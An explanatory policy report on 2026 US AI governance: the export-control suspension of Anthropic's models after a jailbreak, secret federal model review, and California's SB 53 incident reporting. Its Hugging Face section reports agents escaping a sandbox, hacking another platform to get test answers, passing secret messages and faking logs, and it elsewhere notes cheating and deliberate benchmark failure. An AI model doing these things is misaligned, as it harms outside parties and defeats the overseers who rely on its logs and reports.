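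It is impossible to tell from the record how much each of these changes mattered, because they happened together. The bills are also not independent tests, since legislators copied one another and the same companies lobbied on many of the bills. The closest comparison is between SB 1047 and SB 53, because the same governor decided both. But his decisions came a year apart, a working group had published a report in between, and several provisions had changed, so even this comparison doesn't show which provision determined the outcome.

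## Licensing in practice: the 2026 federal review of AI models

California's SB 53 and the laws copied from it let developers release models without asking permission. In 2023, licensing had looked more likely. That May, OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. In July, *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, considered requiring licences to release frontier models and perhaps to train them, but said this was justified only for the riskiest work and only if milder rules were inadequate. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed an independent body that would license advanced models if their developers managed risks, tested before release and reported incidents.

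Such a licence needs a defined scope, standards that developers can read in advance, and an agency with the expertise to apply them. The 2023 proposals covered appeals in less detail, probably because American administrative law normally provides them. Before withdrawing a licence, an agency must usually warn the holder in writing and give it a chance to comply, unless public safety requires faster action. The holder can then challenge the withdrawal in court. But in 2026 the government used export controls, which Congress had exempted from most of these protections in 2018.

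### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Commerce Department, rather than Congress, issued the first American rule to require a licence for AI models. The AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025 in the last week of the Biden administration, also sorted countries into three tiers for exports of advanced chips. Eighteen close allies faced few limits. Countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could buy almost none. Most other countries were each capped at roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, with exceptions for small orders and approved data-centre operators.

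The rule also required a licence to export the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted open models, whose weights anyone could download, and any closed model weaker than the best open one, so the control would have loosened automatically as open models improved.

Companies could read the scope and criteria, but the rule had no statute of its own to protect it. On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the duties were due to begin, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule. Nobody applied the tiers, so the rule provides no evidence on whether such licences work. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the rule would have created the export-control list's category for model weights. Because of the withdrawal, that category did not exist when officials wanted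 to restrict a model a year later.

### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Mythos was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The White House prepared an executive order in response but withdrew it just before the signing ceremony, after technology executives had already assembled (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, *New AI Executive Order*, 2026). President Trump signed a new version on 2 June. It gave the government up to 30 days with a model, rather than the 90-day review officials had considered earlier, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*.

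The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects government networks, decides which models are "covered frontier models". Because the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, it could miss a model that is bad at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon.

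Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers by 1 August. Under it, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would get the model early. The order places the 30 days before release to these partners, though news reports often described the period as a review before public release. The order sets no limit on how long a model may stay with the partners before it is released to the public.

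Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory licence or preclearance. But it doesn't forbid an agency to restrict a model under some other law, and section 5 expressly preserves agencies' existing powers. The order also gives developers no rights they can enforce in court. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order relies on existing funds and leaves unclear what resources agencies would have for the benchmark. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the benchmark is nonetheless the foundation a mandatory system would need.

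### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive security work. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either version.

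The department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell one company, in confidence and with immediate effect, that a particular export needs a licence. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). The licence requirement therefore applied to foreigners anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees, though not to lawful permanent residents.

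Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both versions for everyone. Its business customers would have had trouble checking too. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that a company might have built Fable 5 into an internal tool that foreign staff used without knowing which model they were using. The firm described the case as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

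### The dispute over the danger

The government acted on a report from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found jailbreaks, prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards, and used them to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive reportedly took the findings to the Treasury secretary, and officials had security experts check them before acting, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*, which relays The Wall Street Journal.

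David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest public defence of the directive. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out his defence beside Anthropic's reply. Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable, and that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. By his account, Anthropic refused, and the administration reluctantly used export controls as a last resort. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless explains that if a jailbreak might give foreigners dangerous capabilities, the cautious course is to stop access at once and settle the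 technical merits later.

Anthropic disputed the danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that no safeguard in the industry was immune to such jailbreaks. It argued that recalling models for such flaws would stop nearly all new releases. It later gave other models the examples from Amazon's report. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same exploit code.

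The two accounts are partly compatible. Anthropic had deliberately set its safeguards to block many requests that were probably harmless, and it said the jailbreak unblocked only requests of that kind. Officials could accept this and still worry that someone had bypassed the safeguards within three days of launch, because the next bypass might allow something worse. But the same worry would apply to other companies' models, and the government reportedly had no plans to control models with comparable abilities.

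The administration was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June directive. But the warning came from one of Anthropic's main business partners, and two weeks later officials asked OpenAI to limit a release too. The evidence is consistent with a real security concern that was harder to resolve because of the hostility, though outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

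### Whether access is an export

The legal basis was weak in places. The letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but restricted all foreign nationals worldwide. It also cited a statutory power to impose interim controls on emerging technology. The Harvard Law Review essay questions whether letting someone use a model counts as "releasing" its technology, because the user sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the weights or source code. The department had long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

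The government could argue that a foreign company with access to a model can copy much of its ability through distillation. According to the essay, however, export rules don't treat ordinary compiled software as a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes recover the source code from it. Rozenshtein found the legal framework at least plausible because some of a model's answers, such as those about building tools for cyberattacks, could themselves be controlled information. But that argument would justify a ban on all access only if Anthropic's filters couldn't block such answers.

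In its analysis of the June executive order, Just Security predicted that courts would immediately block a licensing system with no plausible basis in statute. The directive, however, did cite a statute. A plaintiff sued on 23 June, eleven days after the letter, and the government lifted the controls a week later, before a court had ruled. A temporary ban can therefore have most of its effect before a judge decides whether it is legal.

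### How the controls ended

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees, and its own foreign staff. Controls stayed in place for everyone else, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Lutnick kept the power to change the list at any time and to reimpose the licence requirement, as The State of AI's *US clears Anthropic to bring back Mythos 5* reports.

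The government lifted the controls on both versions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says that, while working closely with the government, it trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, considered both extremely strong.

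Anthropic also promised the government early access to its most advanced models, fast warnings about serious jailbreaks, staff for joint research, and computing power for official testing. Some of this continued work that began before June. But the promises covered far more than the flaw in Amazon's report, and Anthropic made them while the government controlled whether it could sell its best product. The James Madison Institute warns that a government with this much leverage can start by asking for safety measures and later demand control over what a model may say.

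After the formal controls ended, Mythos 5 was still limited to US organizations that the government had approved, and Anthropic was working with officials to add more.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June, after telling the government who they were. Altman called the limits "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch until the government asked for a restricted one. The administration approved a wider release on 8 July, and OpenAI launched the model the next day, 13 days after the restricted release. No agency had issued an order, and the framework meant to govern such requests did not exist yet.

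The White House said it finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, but did not publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish "baffling", according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

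People familiar with the policy said it exempted models with downloadable weights, which were then less capable than the best closed models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, Politico). If so, the framework left out the models that are hardest to control after release, because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. A company can switch off a closed model, as Anthropic did within hours.

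Groups on both the left and the right pressed for the framework to be published. Public Citizen, the Center for American Progress, Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute were among those that signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). The signatories accepted that some parts might need to stay secret but argued that keeping the rules private favoured the largest developers. Protect Democracy, a group that campaigns against abuses of executive power, had already sued on 1 September to obtain the text and its legal basis (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026).

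On 30 October the government told Protect Democracy that it was withholding all 30 records it had found. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarizes an index of the records, which lists a seven-page framework dated 31 July and 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners officials had cleared to use a model before its release. The earliest message dates from 25 June, five weeks before the framework was finished, so officials were approving individual customers before they had settled the rules.

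The government's reasons for secrecy also changed. In August an official defended keeping the framework private by saying that the government does not need to broadcast everything that is unclassified. By October the government was withholding it partly under an exemption for classified information.

### The case for calling it de facto licensing

The fullest argument that the federal review amounts to licensing is Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. He concedes that no single step created a licence, but argues that by August the executive branch was deciding what standards a model had to meet, who could use it early and when the public could have it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from a think tank with very different politics, had reached the same conclusion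 in June. It added that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to win approval.

A request can work like an order if refusing is risky enough. Suppose a two-week delay would cost a developer $200 million and a ban would cost it $1 billion. Refusing makes financial sense only if the chance of a ban is below 20%. Before 12 June, a developer could reasonably have put that chance near zero. Afterwards, it knew of one company that, by the government's account, had refused a request and lost its newest product within days.

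There are reasons not to call the review licensing. The order disclaims a licence, and open-weight developers reportedly need no approval. The government got a staged release of GPT-5.6 in June without a new law, and OpenAI agreed to the delay, which was short. Companies also have their own reasons to cooperate, because the NSA may know about attacks that they don't, and a staged release gives defenders time to repair vulnerable software.

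But most of these points concern how many developers the system covers or whether it is useful. They don't show that a leading developer with a closed model could safely refuse. For those few companies, "de facto licensing" seems accurate from late June onwards. It is harder to tell whether the approval process remained as strict in the autumn, because the criteria and decisions were secret.

### What the process lacked

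The June directive had few of the features that supporters of licensing asked for in 2023, so its faults are mainly evidence about improvised licensing. The episode shows what officials may do when they are worried and have only a blunt power available, but one case involving one company that was already fighting the government is too little evidence to judge how licensing generally performs.

Officials had no remedy between a request and a ban. Commerce could require a licence from foreign nationals, but the danger did not depend on nationality. An American criminal could have used the same jailbreak, while foreign engineers at Anthropic who might have helped to fix it lost access to the model. A law designed for AI could have let officials demand a repair by a fixed date or restrict only security-related requests. Such a restriction was probably feasible, since an older model now answers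 any request to Fable 5 that the new filter blocks. Sacks's account suggests that the government first asked for a fix and turned to a ban when that failed.

With public criteria, Anthropic could have checked its safeguards before the launch, and the government could have shown that it was treating rivals alike. Some secrecy is justified, because a developer that knew the exact benchmark questions could train a model to fail them on purpose. But officials could keep the questions secret while publishing which kinds of abilities they test, who makes the decision and how severe a jailbreak must be before they act. In June even the industry had no agreed scale for judging severity, and Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google only afterwards.

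The process also had no deadline for a decision. Eighteen days is short compared with the years a nuclear licence can take, but the two biggest cases moved quickly because the president's staff were paying attention to them, and a smaller developer might not get that attention. If officials had to give a decision and reasons within 30 days of receiving a model, delays would at least be visible.

Expertise was available but had no secure role. CAISI could test safeguards. Yet the head of the Commerce bureau that administers export controls told Congress that the June action had not gone through interagency review and did not have to, S&P Global (2026) reported. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, said the administration had not hired the experts such work needs and called the result "almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS. Officials later told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while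 agencies carried out the new order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

### Whether an emergency statute would have been narrower

Days before the June letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a government power to block dangerous models, based on outside assessments and protected against political favouritism. Rozenshtein and Conner also want Congress to write the rules. A statutory emergency power could have narrower grounds for use than export controls. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, the Commerce secretary would have had to find an imminent catastrophic risk. An honest official could not have made that finding if Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, but might have if Sacks was right.

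Such a power would also reach further than export controls, which covered Americans only because Anthropic couldn't separate them from its other users. A statute could explicitly cover every user, as well as a company's internal use of its own model. A clear statute would also remove the legal doubts that gave Anthropic some bargaining power and officials a reason to settle. A single 45-day provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could have covered the entire June ban, which would have ended before most court challenges could begin.

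Conner suggests mandatory disclosure, access to courts and possibly a congressional override. The override would be the weakest of the three because, since a 1983 Supreme Court decision, Congress can normally reverse an executive action only by passing a law, which the president can veto. Disclosure and court review don't need the president's agreement once they are in the statute, though an official could still ask a judge to keep the evidence secret.

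Congress could also let officials keep the power to act at once but require a faster review. The law could require an official to give the developer written evidence within three days and defend the order before a judge within two weeks. Under that rule, the June hearing would have taken place by the 26th, the day Lutnick approved the first users of Mythos 5. The judge could examine classified evidence in private. But judges know little about jailbreaks and usually defer to the government on national security, so the hearing would be more useful if an independent laboratory had first repeated the test on the suspended model and its closest rivals.

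## Reporting in practice: what governments learned and what they missed

The federal government tried requiring reports before it improvised a licence. Its first reporting duty for AI models came from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023.

### A duty that ended with one signature

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industries important to national defence. It directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were using, or planned to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a model. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Companies had to explain how they protected the training run and the finished weights, who possessed the weights, and how the model performed when testers tried to make it do dangerous things. Owners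 of very large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

The Commerce Department sent out its first survey in January 2024, within three months of the executive order. That September it proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, and estimated that no more than 15 companies would have to file. It never published the survey answers. Because no developer had yet officially reported training a model with more than 10^26 operations, the early answers probably covered plans, security and computing clusters rather than finished models.

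President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before Commerce had finished the rule. The Republican platform had promised to repeal the order, which it accused of hindering innovation and imposing left-wing ideas. Some critics also objected to using a defence law this way. But the confidential survey of a few companies was a small part of an order that covered civil rights, workers and immigration as well as safety, and it ended because the whole order was revoked.

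A finished rule would have been harder to undo than the order, because Commerce would normally have had to propose the repeal and take comments. State legislators later copied the order's 10^26 threshold, but they couldn't use what companies had told the government in the survey, because the answers were secret.

### How SB 53's duty works

Since 1 January 2026, a statute, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), has required companies to report critical safety incidents if they have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. This applies whatever the company's revenue. Members of the public can also report incidents. The state must review the developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

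Four kinds of event count under the law. Three require harm: a death or injury after someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights; a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model; and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer under certain conditions, which became important in the summer of 2026.

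The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The developer can amend it later.

Reports go to the governor's Office of Emergency Services, which mainly prepares for disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. Companies and the public file them through a portal linked from the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page of the office's California Cybersecurity Integration Center. Large developers use the same portal to submit summaries of risks from internal use, which are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. All of these documents are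 exempt from the state's public records law. The office can share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, federal agencies or other state agencies, and from 2027 it must report anonymized totals each year.

Only the attorney general can seek a fine, and only from a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A start-up with no revenue that had trained a very large model would still have to report an incident, but it would face no fine under the act for failing to do so.

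### New York and the European Union

New York and Illinois use California's definition of a critical safety incident, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026) in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Copying it spared developers from following three different definitions but gave all three states the same gaps.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the largest models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, sets specific deadlines for these reports. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that reporting deadlines varied, with New York requiring reports within 72 hours and other rules using tiered deadlines.

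| | California | New York, from January 2027 | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable events with harm | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm | Same | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights |
| Reportable events without harm | Some deception of the developer | Same | Serious cybersecurity breaches, under the code |
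| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if urgent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if urgent | 2 to 15 days, depending on the event |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the state's financial regulator | The Commission's AI Office |

The code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including a cyberattack. Nobody has to be hurt.

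### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had turned off the filters that normally block hacking and confined the models to an environment without internet access. AI agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. About 1,200 agents found a message board that other agents were using, and about 700 joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

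Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it, reported it to the FBI and announced it on 16 July. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*, OpenAI's staff connected the attack to their own test only on the weekend of 18 July, roughly ten days after the escape, and told Hugging Face on 20 July. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

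Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the event "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office later said the law was never supposed to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

### Which part of the test failed

Snow did not say which part of the definition the event failed to meet. Three of the four categories are easy to rule out, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. That leaves deception, which has three conditions.

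First, the model must use "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". In July, Arnold and Llerena thought this was arguable. The agents had bypassed their restrictions and tried to cheat, but outsiders didn't yet know whether they had hidden it. In late August, METR and Redwood Research, research groups that OpenAI had given access, reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, so the agents probably met this condition.

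The deception must also take place "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers only tests designed to bring out deception, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking.

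Finally, the model must act "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". This is the condition the event most likely failed. Arnold and Llerena point out that a model's ability to hack on its own makes its actions more consequential, but so do most improvements in AI. The losses were limited and fell far short of mass injury or billion-dollar damage.

There is also a reasonable argument that the agents' actions were reportable. The law lists unsupervised cyberattacks and escapes from a developer's control among the ways a catastrophe could happen, and the agents did both, though not on a catastrophic scale. An official could have decided either way, and the law does not tell developers to report when they are unsure.

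The timing made the decision harder. A report would have been due by 2 August, fifteen days after 18 July. That was before Snow testified and weeks before METR and Redwood published their evidence about the logs. Arnold and Llerena object that a report is supposed to produce this kind of information, so the law shouldn't require a company to have it before the duty to report applies.

An earlier version of SB 53 would probably have covered the breach. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the July 2025 text counted deception as an incident even without proof that it increased catastrophic risk. It also counted loss of control that damaged property, and Hugging Face's cleanup costs might have qualified as such damage. Senator Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that the vetoed SB 1047 would also have covered the breach. His claim is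 less certain, because SB 1047 also required an incident to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm.

The EU's code, which OpenAI has signed, fits the event better. Its five-day reporting deadline, counted from 18 July, would have fallen on 23 July. Lawyers could still dispute whether the reporting duty applies to a model that OpenAI had not yet released, but GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale.

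### What a near-miss category would add

If SB 53 had also covered near misses, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face breach as soon as it understood what had happened. A near miss here means any case in which a model escapes the environment its developer confined it to, or enters another organization's systems without permission, even if it does no harm.

In that case the state would have gained little time, since OpenAI announced the incident within days. The category would matter more for events that companies keep to themselves. According to Mission Local, Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed.

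A near-miss rule might also have brought an earlier warning. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of test environments. But the reporting deadline runs from discovery, so signs that a company overlooks don't trigger it. Legislators could start the clock when a competent developer should have noticed. That would reward good monitoring but lead to disputes over what the developer should have seen.

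The number of extra reports depends on how broadly legislators define the category. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) mentions dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped tests and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. If the state received 50 such reports a year and spent 20 hours on each, it would need 1,000 hours, a little over half of one official's working year.

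A category that included every attempt to get around a restriction would produce many more reports. METR has found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If one developer ran 100,000 agent tests a month and 1% of them included such an attempt, it would file 12,000 reports a year. Even at one hour each, reading them would occupy nearly seven people full-time, and officials would learn as little from them as they sometimes do from banks' defensive filings. A quarterly total would be more useful than individual reports for events this common.

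OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it passed, but in August it asked California to make developers report when a model bypasses another organization's security (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). This narrow requirement would cover the Hugging Face breach and the German website case, but not a model that escaped into its developer's own network and went no further, even though such an escape could warn of a later attack on someone else.

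Even a timely report would have given the state very little information, because SB 53 requires only a date and a short description. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would need to know, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the agents had, whether there had been similar incidents, and how long the company took to notice. They suggest a simple initial notice, followed by a fuller report once the company has dealt with the problem. They would also let the agency write detailed rules and investigate.

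The outside inquiry shows why investigative powers matter. OpenAI let METR and Redwood examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, though it had detected irregular activity in May. At the company's request, the researchers also agreed not to study how well its safeguards had worked or how it had handled the breach. The public learned a good deal because OpenAI cooperated, but the company could have refused access altogether, and it chose which questions the researchers could answer.

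If a legislature lets an agency define the reportable events, the definition may take years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, and that "reportable incident" still had no settled definition four years later. A legislature could avoid this delay by putting a narrow near-miss category in the statute and letting the agency add to it or adjust the forms.

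### California's September order and November plan

Newsom responded in September with an executive order directing state agencies to develop new safety plans. The order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He brought in outside experts to recommend changes to the state's laws and study how companies and the state could shut down a dangerous model. He also told agencies to speed up work on two new laws, SB 813, on independent assessments, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors.

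The state's Government Operations Agency published its recommendations on 18 November, after consulting the experts and the Office of Emergency Services. It wants California, rather than the companies, to set minimum safety standards, with independent testing from training through deployment. Companies would report more kinds of incidents and would need a verified plan for containing and shutting down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and it could limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

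Most of this needs legislation. The order has the same weakness as Biden's, because Newsom's successor can withdraw it after he leaves office in January 2027. But Governor-elect Becerra supports new rules, and legislators have already put several of the ideas into AB 1. The shutdown power needs stronger safeguards against misuse than wider reporting does, because it could do far more harm if officials handled it badly, even though the plan presents the two as one package.

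### Choices left open by SB 53

Even if the statute changed, officials would still have to decide how to administer it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, identifies three such decisions: which companies the rules should cover, how detailed the companies' safety frameworks should be, and how to triage information about incidents. Its title comes from the approach that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended before SB 53 passed. Under that approach, developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and the government checks what they say.

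Coverage limits apply to incident reports as well as frameworks. SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Developers might therefore not have to report a serious escape by an efficient model below that threshold, even if the law covered near misses. The California Department of Technology invites public comments on the law's definitions on its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page and must send its first recommendations to the legislature by 1 January 2027.

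A more detailed framework is easier to enforce, but SB 53 gives large developers a reason to keep theirs vague, because they can be liable for breaking their own promises. Unclear wording has already been an issue in one dispute. In February, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that it had complied and that a statement in the model's safety report was meant to clarify ambiguous language in its framework (Fortune, 2026). If the state specified a few commitments for every framework to include, companies would have less room to protect themselves by being vague.

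Triage means deciding which reports need action first. An official might start by asking whether the danger is continuing and whether other developers use the same vulnerable software. After a report of stolen weights, the official might need to call other agencies within hours, while a contained escape could wait for a fuller account. Carnegie expects incidents to become more frequent and consequential, which would make poor triage more harmful.

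### Whistleblowers

When a company decides an event is not reportable, its employees may be the only people who can tell the state otherwise. SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can take concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company.

The July 2025 draft of California's AI law protected employees in general and contractors. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticized late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards. An engineer who maintains the computers used in a test might notice an escape before the safety team does, but might not qualify for protection. Outside testers and auditors would not qualify either, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection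 acknowledged when legislators dropped contractors.

One reply is that other employees already have protection. California's general whistleblower law covers workers who report suspected legal violations, and SB 53 expressly preserves their right to use that law to report violations of SB 53 itself. Business groups argued before the vote that the existing law was enough and that a separate one for a single industry would cause confusion.

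SB 53 also lets covered employees go to court over retaliation, and a judge can order temporary relief that stays in force during an appeal. Once an employee shows that speaking up contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing anyway. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to each person who reports through it.

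These replies leave a gap for people outside the safety team who see something dangerous but legal. After the Hugging Face breach, such a person could have relied on the general law if they reasonably believed that SB 53 required a report, but would have had a weaker claim if they had read the definition closely and concluded that no report was required. Removing the job requirement would close the gap for employees and add little burden for companies that do not retaliate.

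### Reports, staff and fines so far

California had published no count of incident reports by early December 2026, and the first yearly totals are due from January 2027. A low total could mean that few serious incidents occurred, that the definition excluded most of them, or that companies did not report them. Assembly Member Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

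Little is public about the staff who review the reports. SB 53 itself appropriated no money. Michael Chen, a member of Carnegie's writing group, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which gives the office some expertise. Another member moved to Anthropic, and an adviser on Carnegie's report moved to OpenAI, so the state is recruiting from the same small group of specialists as the companies it oversees.

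Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, because the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. The first year has largely matched that prediction. A watchdog group made the accusation about GPT-5.3-Codex, and the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

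Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face breach, but no fine under SB 53 had become public by early December. Because the state's emergency office does not consider the breach reportable, a case under the act would probably have to rest on another duty, such as OpenAI's obligation to follow its own safety framework.

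## Surveys and experiments on messages and party cues

Legislators who want stricter AI rules after an incident like the Hugging Face breach have to guess how voters will react. Many voters will never read the bill and will instead rely on party cues, judging it by which politicians support it. Some voters treat these cues as information, reasoning that a party they usually agree with is probably right again, while others follow them out of loyalty.

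### How far a party leader can move voters

Researchers find it hard to tell whether people follow their party or their principles, because the two usually match. Barber and Pope (2018), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, separated the two by using issues on which Donald Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions, such as guns, abortion and the minimum wage.

BYU's *Does political party trump ideology?* describes a study by the university's researchers, who surveyed 1,300 Americans and randomly assigned them to three groups. A control group gave its opinions without reading any statements by Trump. Another group read liberal statements by him, such as his support for a minimum wage above $10, and a third read conservative ones. Many people moved towards whichever position they had read. Strong Republicans, self-described conservatives, people who approved of Trump and people who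 knew little about politics were the most likely to follow him, even when his position was liberal.

Barber and Pope (2023), in *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*, ran a similar test with 978 people and 20 issues, after asking how much each person cared about each issue. They scored opposition as −1, "don't know" as 0 and support as 1. A liberal cue from Trump moved Republicans by 0.32 on issues they did not care about at all and by 0.22 on issues they cared about very much. If everyone who moved switched from opposing to supporting, those shifts equal 16 and 11 percentage points. Conservative cues moved Republicans more on issues they cared about very much (0.18) than on issues they did not care about (0.06). The margins of error overlap in both comparisons, so the effect of caring is less certain than the effect of the cue.

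If the same pattern holds for AI, Trump's support for a safety rule could win over many Republicans, since few voters care strongly about the subject. But his support could also put Democrats off. In a June poll by AIPI (2026), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, 83% of Republicans viewed Trump favourably and 91% of Democrats viewed him unfavourably.

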